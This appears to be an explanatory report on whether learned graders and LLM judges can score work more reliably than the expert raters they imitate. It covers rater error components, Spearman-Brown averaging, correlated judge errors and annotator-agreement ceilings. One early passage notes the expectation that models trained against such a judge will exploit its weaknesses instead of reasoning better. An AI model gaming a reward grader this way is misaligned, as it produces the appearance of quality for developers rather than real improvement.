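# Can a learned grader be more reliable than the experts it imitates?

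## What "reliable" means for a grader

A learned grader is a model that scores work by imitating expert raters. Some developers train one on experts' scores, while others prompt a general-purpose language model with the experts' criteria. Testing programmes use learned graders to mark student essays. AI developers use them, usually under the name "LLM judge" (for large language model), to compare the answers of different systems and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers, the grader scores them, and training makes the highly scored kinds more likely. A computer can check answers directly in much of mathematics and programming but not in philosophy, so there the reward has to come from somebody's judgement or an imitation of it.

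### From disputed marks to a reward

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 442 texts that each defend a position in ethics, decision theory, AI safety or a similar field, along with 951 critiques of them. Six experts scored the critiques from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as strength (how successfully the critique attacks its target), and gave each an overall mark. For one critique of approval voting, a system in which voters may back as many candidates as they like, four raters scored the strength at 0.55, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.94, although their overall marks lay between 0.27 and 0.35. When first marks differed widely, it was usually because raters had read the text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs before it refutes something. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a line of argument worked.

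In a follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an existing language model, on these expert ratings and tested it on critiques held out of training. Their error measure counts how often the model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's marks. In one of five splits of the data, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the training set, and to 0.0532 in a longer run of twelve. The team sees training other models against such a judge as a natural next step, but expects problems with models exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

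Suppose a grader learns from marks given by fallible people, and training then pushes a second model towards whatever the grader scores highly. Can the grader's scores be better than the marks it learned from?

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) evidently think a learned grader can be more reliable than the experts it imitates, at least in one sense. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* describes their benchmark, on which a model earns 100 if it replicates the human ratings perfectly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, explains that the score is the correlation with the experts' average rating, times 100. The researchers expect a model with the best possible ratings to earn only about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. An ideal grader would therefore be right to depart from the human ratings quite often.

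### Three claims under one word

People who call a grader more reliable than an expert may mean that it is more self-consistent, giving the same essay the same score next week while the expert's score drifts. They may mean that its score is closer to the consensus score, the average that an essay would get from an unlimited panel drawn from the same population of experts. Or they may mean that its score is closer to the truth. This is called validity, the correlation of scores with what they ought to measure, such as a diagnosis that a later biopsy confirms.

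Self-consistency is easy to achieve, since a grader that gives every essay a 6 is perfectly self-consistent. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one temperature and proves a more general result. It defines a judge's invariance as the probability that its verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and its sensitivity as the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should. A judge can have any combination of the two, so its sensitivity can't be inferred from its invariance. The paper's measurements suggest that this is a problem in practice. Seven language-model judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, they changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

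The Qwen experiment contains a similar case. Before fine-tuning, when the model had learned nothing from the expert, its ratings were already consistent and barely changed when the team paraphrased a critique. Yet in one test set, it gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below. After fine-tuning, it gave none of them a score that high.

Repetition doesn't make a grader accurate either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve language models score 2,377 student essays several times each. One or two calls per essay were enough for a reproducibility of at least .80, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the scores were less accurate than a second trained human rater's on three of the four English essay sets. A grader's consistency often can't be compared with that of experts because, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out, existing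 benchmarks contain no data on how far human annotators agree with themselves.

The textbook definition of reliability does not settle which claim a speaker is making. Drawing on classical test theory, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, write an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, where T is the expected score over independent replications. Then

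reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

and everything depends on what counts as a replication. If the same expert marks the essay again, T is that expert's own long-run average and the ratio measures self-consistency. If a different expert marks it, T is the consensus score. The ratio is then the single-rater reliability, which is the average correlation between the scores of two experts who rate the same items independently. Neither version of T has to be correct. (On this model a perfect copy of T correlates with X at the square root of the reliability, so a ceiling of 85 would correspond to ratings with a reliability of about 0.72.)

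For the grader that always answers 6, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined, which is at least a sign of a problem. A grader that scored essays by word count would have a reliability of 1, with no such sign, because its marks would vary from essay to essay and repeat exactly.

Some reliability coefficients barely describe the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a language model check short science answers against ten-point checklists, then computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency from its verdicts on 180 answers. The model erred on 4.72% of verdicts, and the coefficient was 0.5223. Error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.5231. In simulation, Zhu kept the model's error rate fixed and moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers varied in quality.

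A grader that comes close to the consensus score meets a more demanding standard, but it can still be far from the truth. At the International Philosophy Olympiad, an essay competition for school students, jurors give marks from 1 to 10 and the organisers average them. One official criterion is persuasive power, and Pfister objects in *Evaluation and Grading of Philosophy Essays at the International Philosophy Olympiad* that an invalid argument can persuade through rhetoric that pleases the reader. If most jurors give such arguments too high a mark, a larger jury will make the same error, and a model that predicts the jury perfectly will reproduce it. Pfister does not measure how often this happens, so it is only a plausible example of shared error, meaning error that all or most experts make in the same direction.

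The usual way to detect shared error is to compare the scores with known correct answers. But The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* notes that the best available answers often come from experts, who make mistakes too, and that some questions have no correct answer. In this report, a contested question is one on which competent experts persistently disagree and no agreed procedure settles who is right. Cooper and colleagues describe nearly the same class as "conceptual" questions, which lack both an accessible ground truth and a widely accepted method, though debate can still make progress on them.

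### The parts of one expert's score

The three claims come apart because an expert's score is a sum of several things:

score = quality + shared error + severity + rater pattern + occasion noise

- Quality is what the score ought to measure.
- Shared error is the amount by which the experts as a group over- or under-rate this particular item.
- Severity is a rater's general tendency to mark lower or higher than colleagues, whatever the item.
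- The rater pattern is a stable, personal way of valuing some items above others. One marker warms to historical learning and another to formal rigour.
- Occasion noise is the variation in one rater's scores of the same item from one day to the next.

Severity and rater pattern are differences from the average expert, so they cancel out, along with occasion noise, when scores are averaged over an unlimited panel. The resulting consensus score is quality plus shared error. Shared error includes any excess harshness common to all the experts.

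The table gives invented marks out of 10 for three essays. Essay B makes a weak argument in beautiful prose, and the experts as a group overrate it by two points. In real marking, nobody sees the columns for quality, shared error and consensus.

| Essay | Quality | Shared error | Consensus score | Rater 1, first marking | Rater 1, second marking | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
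| B | 5 | +2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Rater 1's two markings average 8, 5 and 3. The mean of these scores is one point below the consensus mean, and that gap is severity. With the point added back, Rater 1 still puts essay A one point above the consensus and essay B one point below it. These remaining differences are rater pattern. The changes between the two markings (9 to 7, 4 to 6) are occasion noise.

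Rater 2 is one point lenient on average. After we correct for that, Rater 2's score for essay A is still two points below the consensus, and we can't tell why from these scores. Perhaps Rater 2 dislikes that kind of essay, or perhaps it was a bad afternoon. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that when each rater scores each item once, the interaction between rater and item is mixed up with random error, and only repeated marking can separate them. Their breakdown also has no term for error that raters share. That error is counted in the effect of the item, together with quality, because we can't separate the two by comparing raters.

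*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) follows a common rule that assigns random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. The rule is hard to apply to expert judgement, because a rater's personal tendency is systematic in that rater's scores but close to random across a large panel with varied tastes.

Rater 1 also shows how a grader can get closer to the consensus while getting further from the truth. The average of Rater 1's two markings differs from the true quality of the three essays by one point in total. A grader that copied the consensus exactly would be off by two points, all on essay B, but would still score higher than Rater 1 in any test that used the panel as its standard. Rater 1 is a lucky case, though; Rater 2 is off by seven points.

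### What a grader can shed and what it inherits

Occasion noise is the easiest part of a marker's error for a learned grader to avoid. A marker's bad afternoon has no connection with the text of the essay, so a model fitted to enough marks has nothing stable to learn from it. Removing this noise could reduce error considerably. In a test on 52 critiques, Cooper and colleagues compared Emery Cooper's ratings with the average that the raters reached after seven to eight hours of discussion. Her first ratings differed from that average by 0.123 on their error measure. After she double-checked them, but before she saw the other raters' scores, the difference was 0.077. The drop is not a clean measure of occasion noise, because her second look was more careful, she could consult the verdicts of language models (which seemed to her to help little), and the final average includes her own ratings.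 Still, she apparently would not have defended a good part of her initial error.

A language model can have occasion noise too, because its output is usually sampled at random. The Qwen team avoided this by computing the rating directly from the model's probabilities for the digits 0 to 9.

Differences in severity can be removed with some care. A model trained on many raters' marks will tend towards their average severity if the raters saw similar mixtures of work. If the harshest rater marked all the essays on ethics, the model may learn to give ethics essays low marks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity and use of the scale separately from the quality of the work. When they applied it to 15 people's ratings of machine-written summaries, two systems trained on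 human feedback ranked above the one with the highest raw average.

Prompted graders also differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli found differences of up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale between models that correlated about equally well with the human scores. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a severe grader can correlate well with human scores and still fail half a class. Calibrating on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove.

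Whether a grader reproduces rater patterns depends on whose ratings it learns from. With many raters of varied tastes, the patterns partly cancel, as they do when a panel's scores are averaged. With a single rater, the grader can learn the pattern as easily as it learns quality. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version of the dataset and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the August 2026 version. A model trained mainly on her ratings could become more self-consistent than she is, and closer to her considered opinion than her first ratings are, without coming any closer to what a wide panel of philosophers would say.

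A learned grader reproduces the errors its raters share. These errors recur across raters and are tied to features of the text, just as quality is in the data, so a grader that fits the marks better copies them more faithfully. To remove them, a developer needs information from outside the marks.

Finally, a learned grader adds errors that were in no expert's score, as when the untrained Qwen model scored weak machine-written critiques too high. On average, the grader is closer to the consensus score than a single expert is if its mean squared error against that score is smaller than the expert's combined variance from severity, rater pattern and occasion noise. Its closeness to the truth also depends on the direction of its errors. If it overrates polished prose even more than the experts do, it can predict the panel's score better than a typical expert while judging the essay's quality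 less accurately.

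## The mathematics of averaging raters

Nobody can check a grader directly against the consensus score, because that would require an unlimited panel. But a few experts' independent marks on the same work are enough to estimate how close the grader comes to it. The estimate depends on how averaging affects error.

Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* cites a 1755 letter in which the mathematician Thomas Simpson reported that some prominent people trusted one careful observation as much as the mean of many. The psychologists Spearman, in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910), and Brown, in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities* (1910), worked out how much averaging raises reliability. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue. Both wanted to infer the reliability of a whole mental test from the correlation between its two halves,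 but the same algebra applies to raters.

### From one rater to a panel

Write one rater's score for an essay as C + e. C is the consensus score and e is the rater's own departure from it, which consists of rater pattern and occasion noise. (Severity can wait, since it leaves correlations alone if every rater marks all the essays.) Let V be the variance of C across essays and W the variance of e. Two raters have C in common and nothing else, so the correlation between their scores, which is the single-rater reliability, is

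ρ = V / (V + W)

Now average k raters. Every score contains C, so C survives the averaging with its variance intact. Each rater's error enters the average divided by k and adds W/k² to the variance. There are k such errors. If they are independent, their variances simply add up, and the total is W/k. The reliability of the average is therefore V / (V + W/k). If we choose units in which V + W = 1, then V = ρ and W = 1 − ρ, and a little rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

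reliability of k averaged raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Its square root is the correlation between the panel's average and the consensus score. The table shows both for ρ = 0.4.

| Raters averaged | Error variance left | Reliability | Correlation with the consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

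The second rater adds 0.17 to the reliability. Going from four raters to ten adds only 0.14.

A single-rater reliability of 0.4 is low but realistic for matters of taste. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing for language models, takes its standard from a collection of 11,075 human-rated drawings. In that collection, the single-rater reliability for creativity was 0.39. The median drawing had eight ratings, and the formula gives their average a reliability of 0.84. In 1904 Spearman reported that two observers' judgements of the same people correlated at 0.58 for one characteristic and 0.22 for another. According to Traub, the statistician Karl Pearson replied that anyone who got 0.22 must have hired "the most incompetent observers", given them terrible instructions, or picked a characteristic that invites guessing. If ten observers' judgements correlated with each other at 0.22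 and their errors were independent, their average would have a reliability of 0.74.

### What the formula assumes

Brown doubted that errors of measurement are independent, and he devised a test that he believed showed they weren't. Spearman answered that the mathematics applied only to "accidental" errors. If something linked the errors, such as an illness that affected a person on both tests, he said the investigator needed a better experiment.

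The same problem arises when raters talk before marking or can see each other's marks. Their scores then agree more, and anyone who puts the higher correlation into the formula will mistake the extra agreement for reliability. Similarly, members of a panel recruited from one school share a rater pattern, so their average converges on the view common in that school.

The formula still holds when the whole population of experts shares an error, because C already includes that error. Evans (2021), in *Spearman-Brown formula*, therefore counts correlated errors as invalidity rather than unreliability. The formula can correctly predict how fast a panel approaches its consensus even when that consensus is wrong.

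The second assumption is that all raters have the same error variance. A plain average gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. With two raters, the average is worse than the better rater alone when one rater's error variance is more than three times the other's.

Third, the raters must come from one population, so that new raters correlate with the existing ones as strongly as those correlate with each other. This assumption is doubtful for panels of language models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five models from different providers, but treats the result as an upper bound because averaging does not remove the differences between model families.

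When these assumptions hold, the formula is well supported. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) cites two proofs from 2017 that the formula agrees, in expectation, with the reliability that researchers compute directly for averaged ratings.

Differences in severity matter again when the mark itself has consequences, as with a pass mark. Ten Hove and colleagues distinguish a coefficient of consistency, which ignores these differences, from a coefficient of agreement, which counts them as error. Averaging divides the error by k for both, so the Spearman–Brown formula still applies, but the agreement coefficient starts from a lower ρ. The comparisons below use correlations, so they measure consistency.

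### When a grader beats an expert

Suppose a grader's scores correlate r with those of an expert who had no part in training it. The expert's score is C + e, and the grader knows nothing about this expert's e. The covariance between grader and expert is therefore the same as the covariance between grader and consensus. But the expert's scores are more spread out than the consensus scores, because e adds variance, and a correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of C is √ρ times that of the expert's scores. Hence

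grader's correlation with the consensus score = r / √ρ

A single expert's correlation with the consensus score is √ρ, as in the first row of the table. The grader's correlation with the consensus, r/√ρ, is higher than this when r is greater than ρ. The grader is therefore closer to the consensus than a single expert is if it agrees with experts more than they agree with each other.

A machine that imitates experts can agree with one of them at 0.5 even when the experts agree with each other at only 0.4. This is possible because a comparison between two experts contains both people's errors, while a comparison between an expert and a good grader contains one person's errors plus whatever error the grader has. A grader that reproduced the consensus exactly would correlate with each expert at √ρ, or 0.63 in the example, which is the most r can reach. Treating the agreement between humans as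 the ceiling for a machine sets the ceiling too low, and may lead people to dismiss as a fluke a result that the theory allows.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index has an estimated ceiling of 85. If that estimate is right, a second set of human ratings, independent of the first and equally noisy, would score about 72. A model that scored 80 would be closer to the consensus of raters like these than the published ratings are.

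Many learned graders track the expert consensus less well than a single expert does. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, three human annotators correlated with each other at 0.71, while language-model judges correlated with individual annotators at about 0.65. A judge's correlation with the human consensus is therefore 0.65/√0.71, or 0.77, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. The three judges agreed with each other at 0.83, so comparing only the agreement within each group would wrongly suggest that the judges were more reliable than the annotators.

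### How many experts a grader is worth

The square of the grader's correlation with the consensus score is R = r²/ρ. For a panel of k experts, the corresponding square is the Spearman–Brown reliability. The equivalent panel size is the k at which the two are equal:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Multiplying out gives R(1 − ρ) + Rkρ = kρ, and solving for k gives

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

If ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.5, then R = 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, so the grader correlates with the consensus score at 0.79, while a single expert correlates with it at 0.63. The equivalent panel size is k = (0.625 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.375) = 2.5. By this measure, the grader is better than the average of two experts but worse than the average of three. For the judges in *M-GATE*, k is about 0.6.

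Researchers can use the same equation to calculate how many raters to hire for a given reliability. *PainterBench* aims for 0.75, which requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up. With ρ = 0.4, that means five raters.

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) developed a related measure, rater equivalence, for graders that sort items into categories. It is the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement matches the grader's performance. They also argue for scoring a grader against one rater at a time and averaging the results, rather than scoring it against a panel's majority vote. A researcher can get r in a similar way, by correlating the grader with each held-out expert in turn.

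Equivalent panel size is easy to understand but hard to estimate well. Near the ceiling, small differences in r produce large differences in k. With ρ = 0.4, an r of 0.55 gives a k of 4.7, an r of 0.60 gives 13.5, and an r of 0.63 gives about 190. The estimate is also sensitive to errors in ρ. With r at 0.5, k is 4.6 if the true ρ is 0.35 but only 1.5 if it is 0.45. A study with a few dozen items and two or three raters could easily miss ρ by that much. Concluding from such a study that a grader is better than one expert is much safer than concluding that it is worth five.

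### Why the expert must be held out

The derivation assumed that the grader's marks are independent of the test expert's personal errors. This is false if the test expert supplied the training marks, and the grader then gets credit for copying those errors.

An example shows how much credit a grader can get for copying its teacher's quirks. Suppose the error variance of 0.6 is half rater pattern and half occasion noise, and the grader has learned all of its teacher's stable opinions, quirks included, but none of the occasion noise. It then correlates with the teacher's marks at √0.7, or 0.84. Dividing by √ρ to estimate its correlation with the consensus score gives 1.32, which is impossible. Its correlation with a different expert's marks is only 0.48, and the same division gives a plausible 0.76.

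The grader in this example still correlates more strongly with the consensus than its teacher, whose correlation is 0.63. It is exactly as reliable as the average of two experts, because both have half the teacher's error variance. This is the best a grader could do by faithfully learning one person's opinions. If all of the teacher's error were rater pattern, a faithful copy would be only as reliable as one expert. A grader trained on many teachers can do better because their patterns partly cancel.

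An impossible correlation at least makes the mistake obvious. Usually, though, the grader imitates its expert imperfectly, and the inflated r is still plausible. A researcher who trains a grader on one expert's marks and tests it on the same expert's marks for new essays has held out the essays but not the expert. The resulting r measures how well the grader predicts that expert, which may be worth knowing, but it can't be used in the formulas above.

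The opposite mistake favours the experts. Researchers often take the average of a small panel as the standard and compare both the grader and the individual experts with it. The standard then includes each expert's own errors. With ρ = 0.4 and a panel of four, an expert correlates at 0.74 with an average that includes that expert's marks, but at only 0.52 with the average of the other three. A grader that correlates at r = 0.5 with a single expert correlates at 0.67 with the average of four and 0.65 with the average of three. The grader therefore appears worse than the expert only when the average includes the expert's own marks.

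Leaving each rater out of the average fixes this. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, which tested whether language models could tell how well an advertisement would fit at a given place in a chatbot's answer. The human ratings came from 36 survey participants, who were not experts. In 29 of the 36 cases, GPT-5, the best-known of the models tested, correlated more highly with the average of the remaining raters than the omitted rater did. Beating most raters individually in this way is roughly equivalent to r being greater than ρ.

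### What an unlimited panel still gets wrong

Everything so far has treated the consensus score as the target. What happens to validity, the correlation with quality itself?

Call one rater's validity v. The rater's personal error e is unrelated to quality, so it adds nothing to the covariance between score and quality. It only spreads the marks out. Averaging over an unlimited panel removes that spread and shrinks the standard deviation of the scores by a factor of √ρ, which leaves

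validity of an unlimited panel = v / √ρ

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) gives Hogarth's (1978) version for a finite panel: √k × v / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). As k grows, this approaches an upper limit of v/√ρ.

Suppose that half of the consensus variance of 0.4 comes from quality and half from shared error, such as an undeserved bonus for polished prose, and that polish is unrelated to quality. One rater's validity is then 0.45, and an unlimited panel's is 0.71. In practice, computing these figures requires an independent measure of quality, such as the confirmed diagnoses for the patients whom Lewis Goldberg's clinicians assessed.

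Another way to describe the limit is to count how many independent raters the panel is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors depend on each other provides the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose each rater's error, now measured from the truth, has variance S, and any two raters' errors correlate at φ. The variance of the average error combines k variances of S with k(k − 1) covariances of φS, all divided by k². That comes to S(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. With n independent raters it would be S/n. Setting the two equal gives

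effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number of raters can't exceed 1/φ, however large k becomes. In the example, each rater's error relative to the truth has a variance of 0.8, of which 0.2 is shared, so φ = 0.25 and the cap is four.

| Raters averaged | Correlation with the consensus score | Correlation with quality | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1 |
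| 2 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 | 4 |

This formula looks a lot like Spearman–Brown, but here a high correlation between errors lowers a panel's effective number of raters, whereas in Spearman–Brown a high correlation between scores raises the panel's reliability. Broomell and Budescu put the correlation between scores into the second formula, which then gives a slightly different quantity, the factor by which averaging raises the square of validity. For ten raters in the example, that factor is 2.2, not 3.1.

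Averaging the judgments of experts who agree closely improves validity only a little, whether or not the experts are right. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between forecasters. Averaging any number of such forecasters would give at most 1.29 times the validity of one. In medicine, where Broomell and Budescu report correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, the limit is about 1.13 times.

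A learned grader that comes close to the consensus will usually gain some validity too. If the differences between its scores and the consensus are unrelated to quality, its validity is rv/ρ, so it is more valid than a single expert under the same condition, r > ρ. But that assumption may well be false. In the same example, a grader could judge quality exactly as the panel does but give polish twice the panel's bonus. Its r with a held-out expert would be 0.6, making it equivalent to 13.5 experts as a predictor of the panel, but its correlation with quality would be 0.45, no better than one expert's. Comparing its scores with human marks would not reveal the problem, however many experts supplied the marks.

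Averaging several graders doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label about a thousand items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and notes that this applies even when all ten agree. These figures measure accuracy only approximately. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes the averaging of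 standardised errors, and gives the ratio of raw error variances only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

Hogarth's formula can also be used to compare the judges in *M-GATE* with human annotators. A human annotator's score replaces quality, v is the judges' correlation with annotators (0.65), and ρ is their correlation with each other (0.83). The average of three judges should then correlate with a single annotator at 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 that another annotator achieves. An unlimited number of judges of this kind would reach 0.71, so, on these rounded averages, they would together match about one human annotator.

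## Theory and simulations of learning from noisy expert labels

A panel can reduce its errors by averaging only if several raters mark the same essay. A learned grader can average across similar essays instead, so it can reduce these errors even when each training essay has only one mark, as is often the case.

### How fitting averages the raters

Suppose a model learns to predict essay scores from features of the text by minimising squared error. If a hundred essays have identical features, the model must give them all the same score, and the score that minimises squared error is the mean of their marks. More generally, the model's prediction tends towards the expected score given the features. Errors unrelated to those features, such as those a marker makes when tired, average out as the number of similar essays grows.

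In a hypothetical set of 400 essays, half answer the main objection to their thesis and deserve a 6, while the rest ignore it and deserve a 4. Half of each group are written in polished prose, and every expert gives those essays an extra point they don't deserve. Each essay is marked once, by a different expert, and each mark also includes a personal error with a standard deviation of 2.

| Essays (100 of each kind) | Quality | Consensus score | Model's prediction |
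|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the objection, plain prose | 4 | 4 | 4 ± 0.2 |
| Ignores the objection, polished prose | 4 | 5 | 5 ± 0.2 |
| Answers the objection, plain prose | 6 | 6 | 6 ± 0.2 |
| Answers the objection, polished prose | 6 | 7 | 7 ± 0.2 |

An expert's mark is typically 2 points away from the consensus score, while the model's prediction is 0.2 away (2 divided by the square root of 100). With 40,000 essays, the prediction would be 0.02 away. The extra point for polish would remain, because it recurs in every polished essay and nothing in the marks distinguishes it from the two points that essays earn for answering the objection.

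The model is also closer to the true quality than a single expert mark is, with a root-mean-square error of 0.73 compared with 2.12. But a hundred times as much data would only reduce the model's error to 0.71.

This example is generous to the model because the model's features capture everything that the experts agree on. In real essays, experts may notice a subtle fallacy that the features miss, and the model will then give the essay the average score of superficially similar ones. With plenty of training data, the model's squared correlation with the consensus score equals the share of the consensus variance that its features explain. For a single expert, the squared correlation is ρ. The model is therefore closer to the consensus than an expert is if its features explain a larger share than ρ, which is equivalent to the rule that r must exceed ρ. Noisy experts are much easier to beat,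 since the model has to explain just over 40% of the variance when ρ is 0.4 but more than 80% when ρ is 0.8.

A grader's reliability also depends on how the developer reads out its score. Even if a language model has learned the experts' distribution of scores perfectly, a score sampled from that distribution is as noisy as a random expert's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this: a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of experts never outperforms the best of them on average if it samples from what it has learned. It can outperform them all at low temperature, a setting that makes it choose its most probable output almost every time, which amounts to taking a majority vote of the experts. The researchers trained chess models on the games of players rated up to 1000, and at low temperature the models played at about 1500. A model trained on players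 rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less diverse data.

### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

Many researchers in language processing have assumed that a system can't agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other. In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this claim in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. They quote six papers that assert it, but neither they nor a professional literature search service found a source that establishes it. The service did find six papers reporting 20 systems that had exceeded the agreement between annotators. For these systems, the median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.836.

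These were exceptions. Across all the systems in Boguslav and Cohen's data, the median difference was 0.14 in the annotators' favour. Some of the comparisons are also uneven, because researchers usually report a system's performance as F1 but often report human agreement as Cohen's kappa. F1 combines the share of the system's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, while kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but not for a yes-or-no label. In one of the six papers, many systems matched or exceeded the agreement between two annotators, but only a few exceeded the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

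Comparisons between newer graders and human raters can mislead in the same way. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific figures, a model came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns against reading this as superhuman performance, since an average is easier to match than a single rating.

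Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these problems by simulating the annotators and using the same measures for the annotators and the model. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Two annotators independently labelled items positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). One annotator labelled the first half of 1,000 training items and the other labelled the second half, so no training item had two labels. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these labels, then compared its predictions with both annotators' labels on 100 test items.

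Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58. The model's kappa was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators.

For example, when x is 1, each annotator labels the item positive with probability 0.73, so the two agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The model labels every such item positive, so it agrees with each annotator 73% of the time. Because the annotators follow the same rule, the result would be the same if one person labelled the test items twice. An expert's self-consistency therefore doesn't limit how often a model can agree with that expert either.

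In their second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the task more realistic in three ways:

- They gave the annotators different biases, making one readier to say "positive" and the other equally reluctant.
- They varied how random the annotators' labels were.
- They let a second variable influence the annotators but withheld it from the model.

They tried three levels of each, both with a model that always gave its most probable label and with one that sampled its labels at random. They ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times, and the model beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of the combinations.

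Larger differences in bias between the annotators increased the model's lead. The fitted model was a compromise between the two annotators, closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model also led under the combination of conditions that the researchers consider realistic, in which the annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.61) but differed slightly in bias, and the missing variable had a modest influence.

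All eight losses occurred when the model lacked the second variable. The model that always gave its most probable label lost only once, when the missing variable had the most influence and the annotators were most consistent and had identical biases. The rule about explained variance predicts this, since such annotators make few errors that the model can average away.

The model that sampled its labels had the other seven losses, five of them at the highest level of annotator noise. It probably did better at the lower levels because it was less random than the people it imitated. Training had already taught it how consistent the annotators were, and the simulation then sharpened its probabilities again by the same factor.

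Richie and colleagues chose the strengths of the missing variable so that both outcomes would occur, so the 46 wins don't show how often real graders beat experts. That variable accounted for at most a fifth of the variance in what the annotators responded to, and a grader that can't follow a long philosophical argument may be missing far more. The simulation also has no correct answer apart from the annotators' own tendencies, so it tests closeness to the consensus but doesn't measure validity.

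Richie and colleagues cite a team whose belief in the ceiling led it to pay for a new set of word-similarity ratings in 2015. Models had reached the level of human agreement on the old ratings, but those ratings could still have measured further progress.

Disagreement limits how well a model can appear to do. A paper that Boguslav and Cohen quote describes a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", which is a more defensible claim. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculates this limit for ratings of how safe places look in images. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138. Even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.75 with the mean rating per image. The study's classifier reached 0.262, or 35% of that maximum.

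A single human rater would do only slightly better than the classifier. Dividing by the maximum gives the classifier an estimated correlation of 0.35 with the consensus score, compared with √0.138, or 0.37, for one human rater.

No model should exceed a correctly calculated limit on predictability, except by chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates its limit from half of the annotators and scores the model against the other half. If a model clearly beats the limit, the paper's fixed rule is to suspect a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than announce superhuman performance.

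### Estimating each rater's accuracy without an answer key

Ordinary fitting, like an average, gives every rater's marks the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each rater gives each label for each possible correct answer, uses these rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

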